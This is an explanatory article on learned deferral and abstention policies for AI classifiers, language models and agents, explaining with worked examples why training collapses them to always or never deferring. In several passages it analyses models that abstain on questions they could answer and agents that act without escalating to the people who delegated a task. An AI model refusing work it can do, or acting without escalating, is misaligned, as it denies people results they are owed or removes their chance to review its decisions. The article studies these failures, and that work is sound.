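# Why learned deferral policies collapse to always deferring or never deferring

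## What is a deferral policy, and when has it collapsed?

A deferral policy is a rule that decides, for each case an AI system receives, whether the system answers or hands the case to a person or another model. People can write the rule by hand, or a system can learn it in training. Learned rules have a characteristic failure in which they end up making the same choice on every case, so the system hands over everything or nothing.

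Breast cancer screening offers an example of a working deferral policy. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a scheme that Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested on past Dutch screening exams. An AI model estimates the probability of cancer for each mammogram and separately measures how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is low, the model decides without a radiologist seeing the images. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam, which is the standard procedure. The model decided 38% of the exams alone, and the rates of recall and cancer detection barely changed.

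The policy depends on the threshold that separates "certain" from "uncertain" predictions. If it is too strict, every scan goes to the radiologists and the model does no useful work, and if it is too loose, the model reads every scan. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) note in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* that their own, similar scheme becomes stand-alone AI once every prediction counts as confident. On exams from two screening sites that were new to the model, the model alone (never deferring) caught 84.6% of the cancers, and the average radiologist (always deferring) caught 87.2%. A simulated mixture of the two caught 2.6 percentage points more than the radiologist and raised fewer false alarms.

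In both studies the researchers chose the line themselves, using exams set aside for the purpose. Suppose that a hospital instead adds "pass" to the model's possible outputs and lets training work out when to use it. Early on, the model reads scans badly compared with the radiologists, so passing scores better on nearly every scan, and training makes passing more likely on all of them. In some designs this shift reinforces itself. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed a training loss that weights the model's own mistakes by the probability that it keeps the case, so a model that passes on nearly everything gets almost no training in reading scans. Training can also push the model toward never passing. If each pass carries a heavy penalty and the model starts out overconfident on the hard scans, passing seems not to be worth the penalty on any scan, and training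 eliminates it.

### Declining, deferring and escalating

Three lines of research study this choice, with different assumptions about what happens to a case after the system lets go of it.

In selective prediction, a system may abstain, meaning it declines to answer. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957 and 1970 on the trade-off between errors and refusals. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses the modern formulation, which pairs a classifier with a selection function that outputs 1 for "answer" and 0 for "decline". The selection function usually just compares a confidence score with a minimum, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) explains. The formulation does not include anyone to handle the declined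 cases.

In learning to defer, a case the model doesn't decide goes to a particular expert, and the expert's mistakes count against the system as a whole. Madras and colleagues illustrate how this differs from merely declining to predict, using a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a non-pigmented form of the disease. A model that based the decision only on its own confidence would decline those cases. But if the doctor who would receive them is even worse at recognising that form, the model should keep them despite its low confidence. Declining is the special case of deferring in which the expert's loss is the same on every input.

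Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* that a person can do better than even a very good model because the person often has information the model lacks. Their examples are a doctor who has cared for a patient for years and a content moderator who recognises the cultural context of a post. This also makes the deferral decision hard to learn, because the system must predict where the expert will do better without having that information.

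An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions as well as answering questions, faces the same choice when it decides whether to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) model an agent that makes a prediction and then either implements it or refers the decision to the person who delegated the task. Escalating takes up that person's labour, but implementing a wrong decision is worse. They observe that every tool call or committed change involves an implicit decision not to ask. An agent that never escalates when it is wrong spreads errors at scale, and one that always escalates saves no work. *READY or Not* (2026) also treats an agent's choice between accepting and escalating as selective prediction, but adds an evaluation of what the human reviewers deliver, which selective prediction leaves out.

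Despite these differences, the policy has to make the same comparison in each case. It compares p(x), the chance that the system's own answer to input x is right, with the value of handing over. That value depends on a(x), the chance that the expert's answer is right, or is stipulated if there is no expert.

### Coverage, risk and collapse

Two numbers describe how a policy behaves over many cases. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. Risk is the error rate among those answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why both are needed. One model might answer 5% of questions and get 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers overall and the second gives more right ones, but we can't tell from this which is better at choosing the questions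 it answers. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. If a system has an adjustable confidence threshold, we can check this directly by moving the threshold and plotting risk against coverage. A model trained to abstain usually gives only a single point on that plot.

Coverage and risk become uninformative at the extremes. A system that never defers has 100% coverage, and its risk is its ordinary error rate. A system that always defers has zero coverage and no risk, because it gives no answers that could be wrong, so low risk alone is weak evidence that a policy works.

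To illustrate collapse, suppose half of a clinic's scans are easy and half are hard. The model reads 98% of the easy scans and 70% of the hard ones correctly, and the radiologist reads 90% of each kind correctly. If the model never defers, 84% of the final readings are correct. If it always defers, 90% are. If it reads the easy scans and defers on the hard ones, 94% are correct. Its coverage is then 50%, at a risk of 2%.

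A deferral policy has collapsed when it ends up making the same choice on nearly every input, even though a policy that varied its choice would score better. Experimenters often measure only whether the choice is nearly constant, since that is easy to count. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained language models on tasks including school mathematics, with an "I don't know" option. They count a run on the mathematics task as collapsed if the model ends up answering at most 20% of the test problems, and as surviving if it answers at least 60%. This rule is sensible when the model can solve most of the problems, but when nearly all of them are beyond it, answering 10% might be exactly right.

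### Ways to price a handover

"Would score better" presupposes a score, and the score has to put a price on handing over. Designers do this in several ways:

- A fee, c, for each deferral, on top of whatever errors the expert makes. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) states the resulting rule for numerical predictions: consulting an expert pays when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.
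- A fallback reward, f, for handing over, on a scale where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.
- An error penalty, λ. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, describe this as an increasingly common prescription against hallucination, the confident false statements of language models.
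- A quota. The designer fixes the coverage and asks for the lowest risk, as in *SelectiveNet* (2019), or fixes the tolerable risk and asks for the highest coverage.

The fee, the reward and the penalty each set the weight of a handover relative to a wrong answer. Each implies a threshold t, the confidence below which handing over is better than answering (with λ = 1 and no expert, t is one half). Under a quota, that weight is implicit and depends on how many cases the system has to keep and how hard those cases are.

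The penalty for deferring can change which policy is best. If each correct reading in the clinic earns one point and each deferral loses 0.05, the mixed policy still scores highest, at 0.915 points per scan against 0.85 for always deferring and 0.84 for never deferring. If each deferral loses 0.25, the mixed policy drops to 0.815 and never deferring scores highest.

### How training arrives at a policy

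The score designers care about, the count of wrong final decisions, is hard to train on directly. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works by calculating which small changes to the model's parameters would reduce the loss, and by how much. The count rarely provides this information, because it stays flat under most tiny changes and jumps when a decision changes. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth function that replaces the count, and hope that whatever minimises the surrogate also does well on the real score. A surrogate is "consistent" if this holds for its best possible solution, given unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

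Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, build such a surrogate by treating "defer" as one more label. The network scores each possible answer and the option to defer. A softmax then turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The shares add up to one, so increasing one leaves less for the others. With scores of 1 for "cancer", 0 for "no cancer" and 2 for "defer", the shares are about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, and the system defers because the share for "defer" is the largest.

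Language models often learn to abstain by reinforcement learning instead. In a policy gradient method, the model samples an output, a grader assigns it a reward, and an update makes that output more or less likely according to the reward. The method learns only from sampled outputs, so if the model has almost stopped answering a certain kind of question, it gets little information about the reward for answering.

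GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a widely used version. For each prompt, the model produces a group of answers, eight in the experiments of *The Halt Vector* (2026), and the method scores each one by its reward minus the group's average. Many implementations also divide by the spread of the rewards within the group, as in the formula in *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026). Suppose λ is 1 and the eight outputs are one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. The average reward is −0.25. Without the division, the right answer gets +1.25, each wrong answer −0.75 and each abstention +0.25, so abstaining becomes more likely even though its reward is 0. If all eight outputs are abstentions, each reward equals the average, so the rewards have no effect on the update.

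In that case, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) points out, only the KL term remains, which is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model and use the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence to measure how far the new output probabilities have drifted from the old ones. The divergence is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old. It is zero when the two models agree. One would expect the penalty to pull a model back when it starts to abandon answering altogether, but whether it does depends on how strong the pull still is once the model has drifted that far.

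### Three routes to a constant policy

Suppose that the clinic's trained model passes on every scan, or on none. There are three quite different explanations.

That policy may be correct at the given price. At a fee of 0.25, the clinic's model should never defer. If each handover instead earned a bonus of 0.10 points, the model should always defer, since even an easy scan would be worth 1.00 if the radiologist read it and 0.98 if the model did. Nothing has gone wrong in training in either case. A better training method would only reach the same policy sooner, and getting a different policy would require changing the price. By the definition above, neither case is collapse, although the coverage figures look identical to those of a collapsed policy.

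Alternatively, a mixed policy can have the best true score while a collapsed policy has the best surrogate loss in training. This is particularly likely when a model of limited size learns from limited data, a case that consistency guarantees do not cover. A perfect optimiser would then find the collapsed policy, and longer training would not help.

The optimiser can also get stuck before reaching the mixed policy, even when the deferral penalty and the loss both favour it. A model that abstains in all of its samples gets no training signal towards answering again, however high the reward for answering. Che and colleagues produced such a case, in which the model stopped answering questions it could still get right when forced to answer.

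To tell these causes apart, one can look for a policy that defers on only some inputs and that the same model could carry out, for instance by thresholding its confidence, and score it using the stated deferral penalty. If no such policy beats the constant one, the penalty explains the collapse. If one does, the next step is to compare the two policies' training losses. A higher loss for the better policy points to the loss function, and a lower one points to the optimiser. Both can contribute in a real run, and failing to find a better policy does not prove that none exists.

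## At what prices is it right to defer always, or never?

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a recognition system should decline to answer, a result now called Chow's rule. Suppose a right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and declining has a fixed loss of d. If the system's answer on input x is right with probability p(x), answering has an expected loss of 1 − p(x), so declining is better when p(x) is below 1 − d. The overall loss is the average over all inputs, and no decision affects any other, so a policy that makes the better choice on every input also has the lowest overall loss. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that when p(x) is exactly 1 − d, the two choices have the same expected loss and the system can make either.

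With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. The system doesn't need exact probabilities to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that it doesn't matter whether p(x) is above 0.88 or above 0.96, since both are above 0.8. The rule can also favour the same decision for every input. On a yes-or-no question, the better of the two answers is right at least half the time, so if d is above 0.5, the system should never decline.

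### Putting the prices on one scale

The same reasoning gives thresholds for the other ways of pricing a handover. With an error penalty λ, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better if p exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) use this threshold in *Honesty over Accuracy*. With a fallback reward f, answering earns p on average and handing over earns f, so the threshold is f. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju charge a labour cost, L, for each escalation and an error cost, W, for each wrong decision the agent implements. Acting costs (1 − p)W on average, which is less than L if p exceeds 1 − L/W.

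These schemes are equivalent, because adding a constant to all three rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change which policy is best (though it can affect training). Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Adding λ to each and dividing by 1 + λ gives 1, λ/(1 + λ) and 0, so the fallback reward is λ/(1 + λ). *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses rewards of 1, 2t − 1 and −1. Adding 1 to each and halving gives 1, t and 0, so t is the threshold.

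When there is an expert, the average value of deferring on input x is a(x) − c, so the system should defer when a(x) − c exceeds p(x). Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove this in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* for a small model that can defer to a larger one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is the special case in which the expert is always right, because in their setting the human's preference defines the right decision.

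| Scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | Handing over | Answer if p exceeds | Example with threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's cost d | 0 | −1 | −d | 1 − d | d = 0.2 |
| Error penalty λ | 1 | −λ | 0 | λ/(1 + λ) | λ = 4 |
| Fallback reward f | 1 | 0 | f | f | f = 0.8 |
| Labour cost L, error cost W | 0 | −W | −L | 1 − L/W | W = 5L |
| Expert with fee c | 1 | 0 | a(x) − c on average | a(x) − c | a = 0.97, c = 0.17 |

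Shaikh (2026) combines the last two rows in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, which studies an agent that can hand a task to a stronger model while it is still reasoning. In the notation used here, the threshold at the end of the reasoning is a − L/W. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and calling it costs a tenth as much as an error, the agent should call it when its own chance of success is below 0.8. Earlier on, the threshold is higher, because the agent would also have to pay for the rest of its own reasoning. (Shaikh derives this for an agent that either escalates now or finishes the task itself. Waiting for more evidence has some value too, which changes the exact threshold.)

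The error penalty is the easiest of these numbers to misjudge. Raising λ from 1 to 4 moves the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, but raising λ from 20 to 100 moves the threshold only from about 0.95 to 0.99. A model whose chance of being right is at most 95% on every question should abstain on everything once λ exceeds 19.

### A worked example

Suppose a system's cases fall into three groups. Half are easy, and the system gets 95% of them right. Another 30% are of medium difficulty, and it gets 70% right. The remaining 20% are hard, and it gets 40% right. The expert gets 97% right in every group.

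Deferring raises the chance of a right answer by 0.02 on the easy cases, 0.27 on the medium ones and 0.57 on the hard ones. Each group is worth deferring as long as the fee is below its gain, so the best policy changes when the fee passes each of these three values.

| Cases deferred | Share deferred | Final accuracy | Accuracy if the same share is deferred at random | Best for fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
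| All | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% | below 0.02 |
| Medium and hard | 50% | 96.0% | 86.8% | 0.02 to 0.27 |
| Hard only | 20% | 87.9% | 80.6% | 0.27 to 0.57 |
| None | 0% | 76.5% | 76.5% | above 0.57 |

Always deferring is right when the fee is below the smallest gain from deferring any input, and never deferring is right when the fee is above the largest. A mixed policy is best at fees in between, and this range is wider when the gain varies more between inputs. At a fee of 0.10, for instance, deferring only the medium and hard cases scores 0.91 points per case, against 0.87 for always deferring and 0.765 for never deferring.

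This assumes that the system can distinguish the groups. If it can't, its estimated chance of being right is 76.5% on every case, and deferring any case appears to gain 0.205 before the fee. The system then can't use either intermediate policy, so it should defer everything when the fee is below 0.205 and nothing when it is above. At exactly 0.205, both constant policies score 0.765, while a system that recognised the easy cases could score about 0.858.

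A partly informative signal gives an intermediate result. If the system recognises the hard cases but cannot tell easy cases from medium ones, its accuracy on the easy and medium cases together is about 85.6%, and it should defer every case when the fee is below about 0.114. With full information, it should defer every case only when the fee is below 0.02.

### Confidence that does not discriminate

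A confidence signal discriminates if it tends to be higher when the system is right than when it is wrong. Calibration instead requires the system to be right on, say, 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% confidence. In the example, a system that reports 76.5% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its signal is useless for deciding which cases to defer.

A signal can also rank cases well but give the wrong probabilities. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates this with a model that predicts a patient's risk of aggressive prostate cancer. Dividing all its predictions by ten doesn't change the ranking of patients, but a man whose real risk is 40% would be told it is 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy he needs. If the deferral system in the example divided its confidence by ten, it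 would defer everything at a fee of 0.10, where the threshold is 0.87. Always deferring would be a mistake here, and lowering the threshold to 0.087 would correct it, whereas no threshold helps when the signal doesn't discriminate.

With an expert, even a confidence signal that discriminates well may not be enough, because the decision depends on the gain, a(x) − p(x), and not on p(x) alone. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that thresholding confidence is optimal if the expert is equally accurate on all inputs. They also describe how it can fail when the expert is good at only some kinds of input, like the doctor in the melanoma example, or when some inputs have randomly wrong labels. Confidence is low on the mislabeled inputs, but the expert does no better on them, so deferring adds the fee without improving accuracy.

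If the expert and the system find the same cases hard, the system may have no reason to defer some cases and not others. Suppose that in the example the expert is right 5 percentage points more often than the system in each group. The system should then defer every case at fees below 0.05 and none at fees above it, even though it can tell the groups apart perfectly. A constant policy is therefore optimal at every price if neither the system's confidence nor any other information it has indicates where the expert's advantage is larger. Changing the price can then only switch the system between always deferring and never deferring.

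### What right-or-wrong grading implies

If the fallback reward is 0, the threshold is also 0, so answering is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most evaluations of language models score answers this way, giving one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining is then never among a model's best responses, whatever it believes about the possible answers. In one of their examples, a model is asked for Kalai's birthday, which it doesn't know. Guessing a random date has roughly a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while saying "I don't know" has none.

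"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that admits when it is uncertain and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher when abstaining earns no credit, which is the rule in nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric that may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing a false statement. The paper concludes that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

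The argument is hard to dispute as a claim about the best policy under this grading. A model that never abstains is following the correct policy for the price, and by the definition used here it hasn't collapsed. Kalai and colleagues also claim that this grading is why hallucinations survive the later stages of training. The mathematics doesn't establish that causal claim, because benchmark scores affect a model only through what its developers decide to train for.

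Mohamadi and colleagues' tests fit the causal claim without proving it. They told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made little difference. Never abstaining would have been the right policy under right-or-wrong grading, but at a penalty of 100, a model that gets 10% of its answers wrong loses about nine points per question, while one that always abstains loses nothing. The models may, however, have ignored the penalty for another reason, such as being poor at judging their own accuracy.

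Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold, t, in the instructions and penalise each error by t/(1 − t) points, which is the penalty formula from the table solved for λ. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. For 0.75 the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3. A single model can in principle be the best at every stated threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, but if the threshold isn't stated, which model is best depends on a penalty that the models aren't given. Training with one fixed penalty has a similar limitation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes that each value of λ gives only one trade-off between accuracy and coverage.

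### Comparing a policy with both constants

Mohamadi and colleagues trained copies of a small language model on logic puzzles, using a different error penalty for each copy. The copy trained with λ = 20 abstained on every puzzle. At that penalty the threshold for answering is about 0.95, and the model may not have been able to solve any puzzle that reliably, in which case always abstaining was the right policy. They describe the outcome as the conservative end of a range of behaviours.

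But they also scored each copy at penalties other than its own. When a wrong answer loses 20 points, the copy trained with λ = 10 averages 0.559 points per puzzle, while always abstaining scores 0. The copy trained with λ = 20 started from the same model and trained on the same puzzles, so it could have learned a much better policy than the one it collapsed to. The penalty therefore doesn't explain the collapse, which must come from how gradient training can miss the threshold.

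Medical researchers routinely use decision curve analysis to compare a decision rule with both constant policies over a range of prices. Vickers and colleagues explain it with a hypothetical study of men who might need a prostate biopsy, 10% of whom have aggressive cancer. A doctor who would biopsy anyone with a risk above 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The analysis counts the cancers found and subtracts the unnecessary biopsies, each weighted by t/(1 − t), where t is the risk threshold, so the weight is one ninth at a threshold of 10% (*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, 2025). In the hypothetical study, using the prediction model is better than either constant policy, except at thresholds below 2 or 3%, where it is better to biopsy everyone. Vickers and colleagues consider such a low threshold hard to justify for a painful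 procedure that can cause sepsis, so they recommend the model.

### Changing the price

Varying the price also helps when we don't know the best policy. *MeterRouter* (2026) describes a router, a system that decides which language model should handle each question. When trained at three different prices for one of the models, the router gave that model the first turn on 92% of questions at a tenth of the usual price, 23% at the usual price and none at ten times the usual price. This variation makes it unlikely that the router had collapsed, which someone might have concluded from the highest price alone. It doesn't show that the router switches at the right prices.

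*When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) reports that several routers come close to always deferring as the budget grows. They send nearly every question to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model available to them, even where cheaper models do about as well. Always using the strongest model is nearly optimal if unspent budget is worth nothing, but it wastes money if savings count, as the paper assumes.

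A sudden switch from one constant policy to the other suggests a signal that barely discriminates, as in the system above that flips at a fee of 0.205. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found that, with medical images, slight changes in the cost of deferring also led to large changes in how much the learned policies deferred, and small changes in the threshold sometimes made them defer everything. The signals did carry some information, since the images deferred first were mostly ones the models had got wrong. The models' choices got worse once they deferred about 15% of images with one method, or 40% with the other.

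### Comparing with random deferral

A policy that defers 20% of its cases to a better expert will improve accuracy even if it picks them at random. The accuracy of random deferral lies on a straight line between the system's accuracy and the expert's, and *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses this line as a baseline. In the three-group example, deferring a random 20% of cases raises accuracy from 76.5% to 80.6%. Deferring the hard cases instead raises it to 87.9%, which is 7.3 percentage points more than random deferral does.

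A policy that defers at random scores a weighted average of the scores for always deferring and never deferring, so it can't beat the better of the two. Any policy that beats both at some fee therefore also beats deferring at random at the same rate. The reverse isn't true, since at a fee of 0.60, deferring only the hard cases is far better than deferring at random but slightly worse than never deferring. The random comparison is mainly useful when nobody has settled on a fee, because it shows whether the policy picks cases better than chance.

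In a pilot reported in *Routing Beyond Task Categories* (Tariq and Guinan, 2026), two routers had to choose among four language models before seeing any answers. The questions came from LAB-Bench, a benchmark of biology research skills. At accuracy targets of 50% and 60%, both routers sent all 120 test questions to Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model, which got 71 right. Price explains this apparent collapse, because the routers picked the cheapest model whose predicted chance of success reached a threshold, and the thresholds were never above 0.45. Always using GPT-5.6 Luna would have given 82 right answers. By the study's cost figures, each extra right answer would have cost a little under a fifth of a cent, so anyone who valued a right answer at more than that would have preferred always using Luna to always using Haiku.

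For the follow-up, Tariq and Guinan trained a deferral policy that read Haiku's response before deciding whether to call a second model. On 144 new questions, it called GPT only four times, after one abstention and three refusals, and two of those calls turned a failure into a right answer. The policy got 87 questions right, compared with 85 for Haiku alone. They then calculated that choosing at random which of Haiku's 16 non-answers to pass to GPT would have averaged 86.14 right answers at the same cost, 0.86 fewer than the learned policy.

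This is a demanding baseline because the lottery already uses information about when Haiku failed to answer. That information seems to account for most of the benefit. Deferring all 16 questions Haiku failed to answer gave 92 right answers, but cost slightly more than the study's budget. The sample is also too small to settle whether the learned policy's choices are better than chance. In a related comparison, the learned policy beat a lottery with odds based on earlier questions by 0.95 percentage points (95% interval −0.45 to 2.95).

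### Comparing risk at the same coverage

Policies that answer different numbers of questions are hard to compare with a single score, because every such score implies a price for abstaining. Zhang and colleagues state this price for the usual scores. Accuracy over all questions scores an abstention the same as a wrong answer, equivalent to a fallback reward of 0. The hallucination rate, the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, scores it the same as a right answer, equivalent to a reward of 1. Accuracy minus the hallucination rate scores it halfway between the two, equivalent to λ = 1.

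The choice of score can reverse a ranking. In their example, one model answers only 5% of questions and a second answers 80%. The first has a hallucination rate of 0.05%, compared with 8% for the second, but it answers only 4.95% of all questions correctly, while the second answers 72% correctly. The second model scores higher if λ is below about 8.4, and the first scores higher above that. Even abstaining at random lowers the hallucination rate, so a better score need not reflect better choices about when to abstain.

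Zhang and colleagues therefore compare risk, the error rate among answered questions, at matched coverage. They take a system with an adjustable confidence threshold and move the threshold until the system answers the same share of questions as the model trained to abstain (73%, for example). This removes the price from the comparison. If the trained model still has a lower risk, it may have become better at answering the questions, at choosing which ones to answer, or both.

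The method needs a policy that answers some questions and not others. If a model always answers, the threshold has nothing to exclude, and if it always abstains, there is no error rate to compare. A model that has stopped answering can still be tested by making it answer every question, recording its confidence each time, and checking whether answering only above some confidence threshold scores higher than always abstaining.

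## What does a consistent training loss guarantee?

If a mixed policy does better than always deferring and never deferring at the stated fee, but training still ends with one of those two constant policies, the training loss may be the cause. Designers would like to minimise the share of wrong final decisions, whoever made them, which is called the true deferral loss. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the best policy under this loss is the earlier rule with a fee of zero, which answers with the most likely label unless the expert is at least as likely to be right.

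Gradient descent can't use this loss directly, and finding the best policy by other means is hard even for very simple models. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied pairs made up of a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule, each of which splits the input space with one flat boundary. They prove that even when some pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair with an error rate noticeably below one half, unless NP = RP, which most computer scientists think is false. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find an error-free linear classifier whenever one exists.

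The proof uses an expert who always answers "negative". Suppose a case is positive only if it lies on the right side of two boundaries. A perfect system defers every case on the wrong side of one boundary, where "negative" is correct, and lets the classifier check the other boundary. Finding that system requires finding both boundaries from examples, which is already known to be hard. Mozannar and colleagues also give an exact search method, but it needs two yes-or-no variables for every training example and works only for moderately sized problems. For larger problems, researchers use surrogate losses.

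### Weighting the classifier by its chance of deciding

The loss that Madras and colleagues proposed stays close to the structure of the problem. A gate, the part of the model that chooses between answering and deferring, outputs a probability π of deferring on each input. The loss for a case is then, on average,

(1 − π) × (classifier's loss) + π × (expert's loss).

At π = 0.99, the classifier's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be in ordinary training. The slope of the loss with respect to π is the expert's loss minus the classifier's, so training raises π wherever the classifier is currently worse. If the classifier starts out worse than the expert everywhere, the gate soon defers everywhere, and under plain gradient descent the classifier then improves too slowly for the gate to return any cases to it. If the gate uses a sigmoid, the usual function for turning a score into a probability,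 it also becomes hard to change, because its gradient contains the factor π(1 − π), which is about 0.01 at π = 0.99.

Madras and colleagues give the gate the classifier's prediction as an input. They suggest blocking the gradients that flow from the gate back into the classifier, so that the classifier stays a good predictor on its own. This prevents training from distorting the classifier's predictions to influence the gate, but the factor 1 − π remains.

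The same kind of loss can also lead to a policy that never defers. Mozannar and Sontag extended it to problems with many labels, using cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label) for the classifier and a loss of 1 or 0 for the expert. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with simulated experts who knew some classes perfectly and guessed on the others. The model learned never to defer. They attribute this to the classifier's loss on the training images falling towards zero while the expert's loss stayed constant.

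With unlimited data, this version errs in the opposite direction, because the two losses are on different scales. Suppose an input has three possible labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A classifier that reports exactly these probabilities is right 60% of the time, but its average cross-entropy is about 0.90. Deferring to any expert with an error rate below 0.90 therefore lowers the loss, even if that expert is right only 20% of the time.

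The mixture loss therefore isn't consistent in the sense introduced earlier, which theorists call Bayes consistency. In *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026) show that replacing the classifier's cross-entropy loss with a hinge loss fixes this for gates that choose between several trained classifiers. The lowest average hinge loss on any input is the classifier's error rate multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of labels. With three labels, the classifier above has a hinge loss of 0.6 and a rival that is right half the time has 0.75, so the gate makes the correct choice. In a test on multiple-choice questions, where small classifiers took the answers of three language models as input, the hinge version got 16.3% of the questions wrong and the cross-entropy version 18.7%, at almost the same average cost.

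### Deferral as one more label

Mao recounts that earlier researchers tried to learn the classifier and the deferral rule as two separate functions, and had trouble finding a consistent loss for more than two labels. Mozannar and Sontag's extra label for "defer" got around this. If q(y) and q(defer) are the softmax shares of label y and of deferral, the loss for a case with true label y is

−log q(y) − [expert is right] × log q(defer),

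where the bracket is 1 if the expert is right and 0 if not. When the expert is wrong, this is ordinary cross-entropy. When the expert is right, the true label and "defer" both count as correct, and the network has to divide its shares between them.

To find the ideal solution, consider many cases with the same input x. Label y occurs with probability η_y and the expert is right with probability a, so the average loss is

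−(sum over labels of η_y log q(y)) − a log q(defer).

Each option has a weight w, which is η_y for label y and a for deferral. Increasing an option's share q lowers the loss at a rate of w/q. These rates must be equal at the minimum, since otherwise moving share from one option to another would lower the loss further. The ideal shares are therefore proportional to the weights. The label probabilities add to 1, so the weights add to 1 + a, and the ideal share is η_y/(1 + a) for label y and a/(1 + a) for deferral.

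Suppose the label probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expert is right 70% of the time. Dividing all four numbers by their sum, 1.7, gives the labels 0.35, 0.18 and 0.06, and deferral 0.41. The system defers, which is correct because the expert is right more often than the most likely label. If the expert were right only half the time, that label would get 0.40 and deferral 0.33, so the system would answer. Dividing every weight by the same number never changes which one is largest, so the ideal solution always makes the best decision and the loss is Bayes-consistent.

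This loss also avoids the starved classifier of the mixture loss. The term −log q(y) applies at full weight to every training case, so the classifier keeps learning even while the system defers everything. It is also convex in the scores, meaning that it has no local minima in which the scores could get stuck. (A deep network's loss is still not convex in the network's own parameters.)

### A usable estimate of the expert's accuracy

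Because a is at most 1, the ideal share for deferral is never more than one half. If the expert is always right and the classifier can only guess between two labels, the ideal shares are 0.25 for each label and 0.5 for deferral. The softmax does not enforce this ceiling, so a trained network can exceed it. Inverting the formula to recover the expert's accuracy gives a = q(defer)/(1 − q(defer)), so a deferral share of 0.6 implies an impossible accuracy of 150%.

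In *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, Verma and Nalisnick (2022) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the classes and 20% of the time on the others. The network's estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images. A consistent loss can still produce such estimates, because consistency only requires the right option to have the largest share at the ideal solution. But a hospital that wants to know how likely a radiologist is to be right needs a more accurate estimate.

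Their alternative is a one-versus-all loss, which replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no questions. The network separately estimates the probability that each label is correct and the probability that the expert is right. The loss is the sum of the ordinary log losses for these questions. In the example above, the ideal estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the labels and 0.7 for the expert, and the system again defers because 0.7 is the largest. The estimate for the expert always lies between 0 and 1, and it no longer has to add up to a fixed total with the label estimates.

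Verma and Nalisnick prove that this loss is Bayes-consistent too. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the softmax version with its estimates capped at 1. The whole system's accuracy was about the same or slightly better. However, the label estimates need not add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick warn that one-versus-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

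### Consistent losses and limited models

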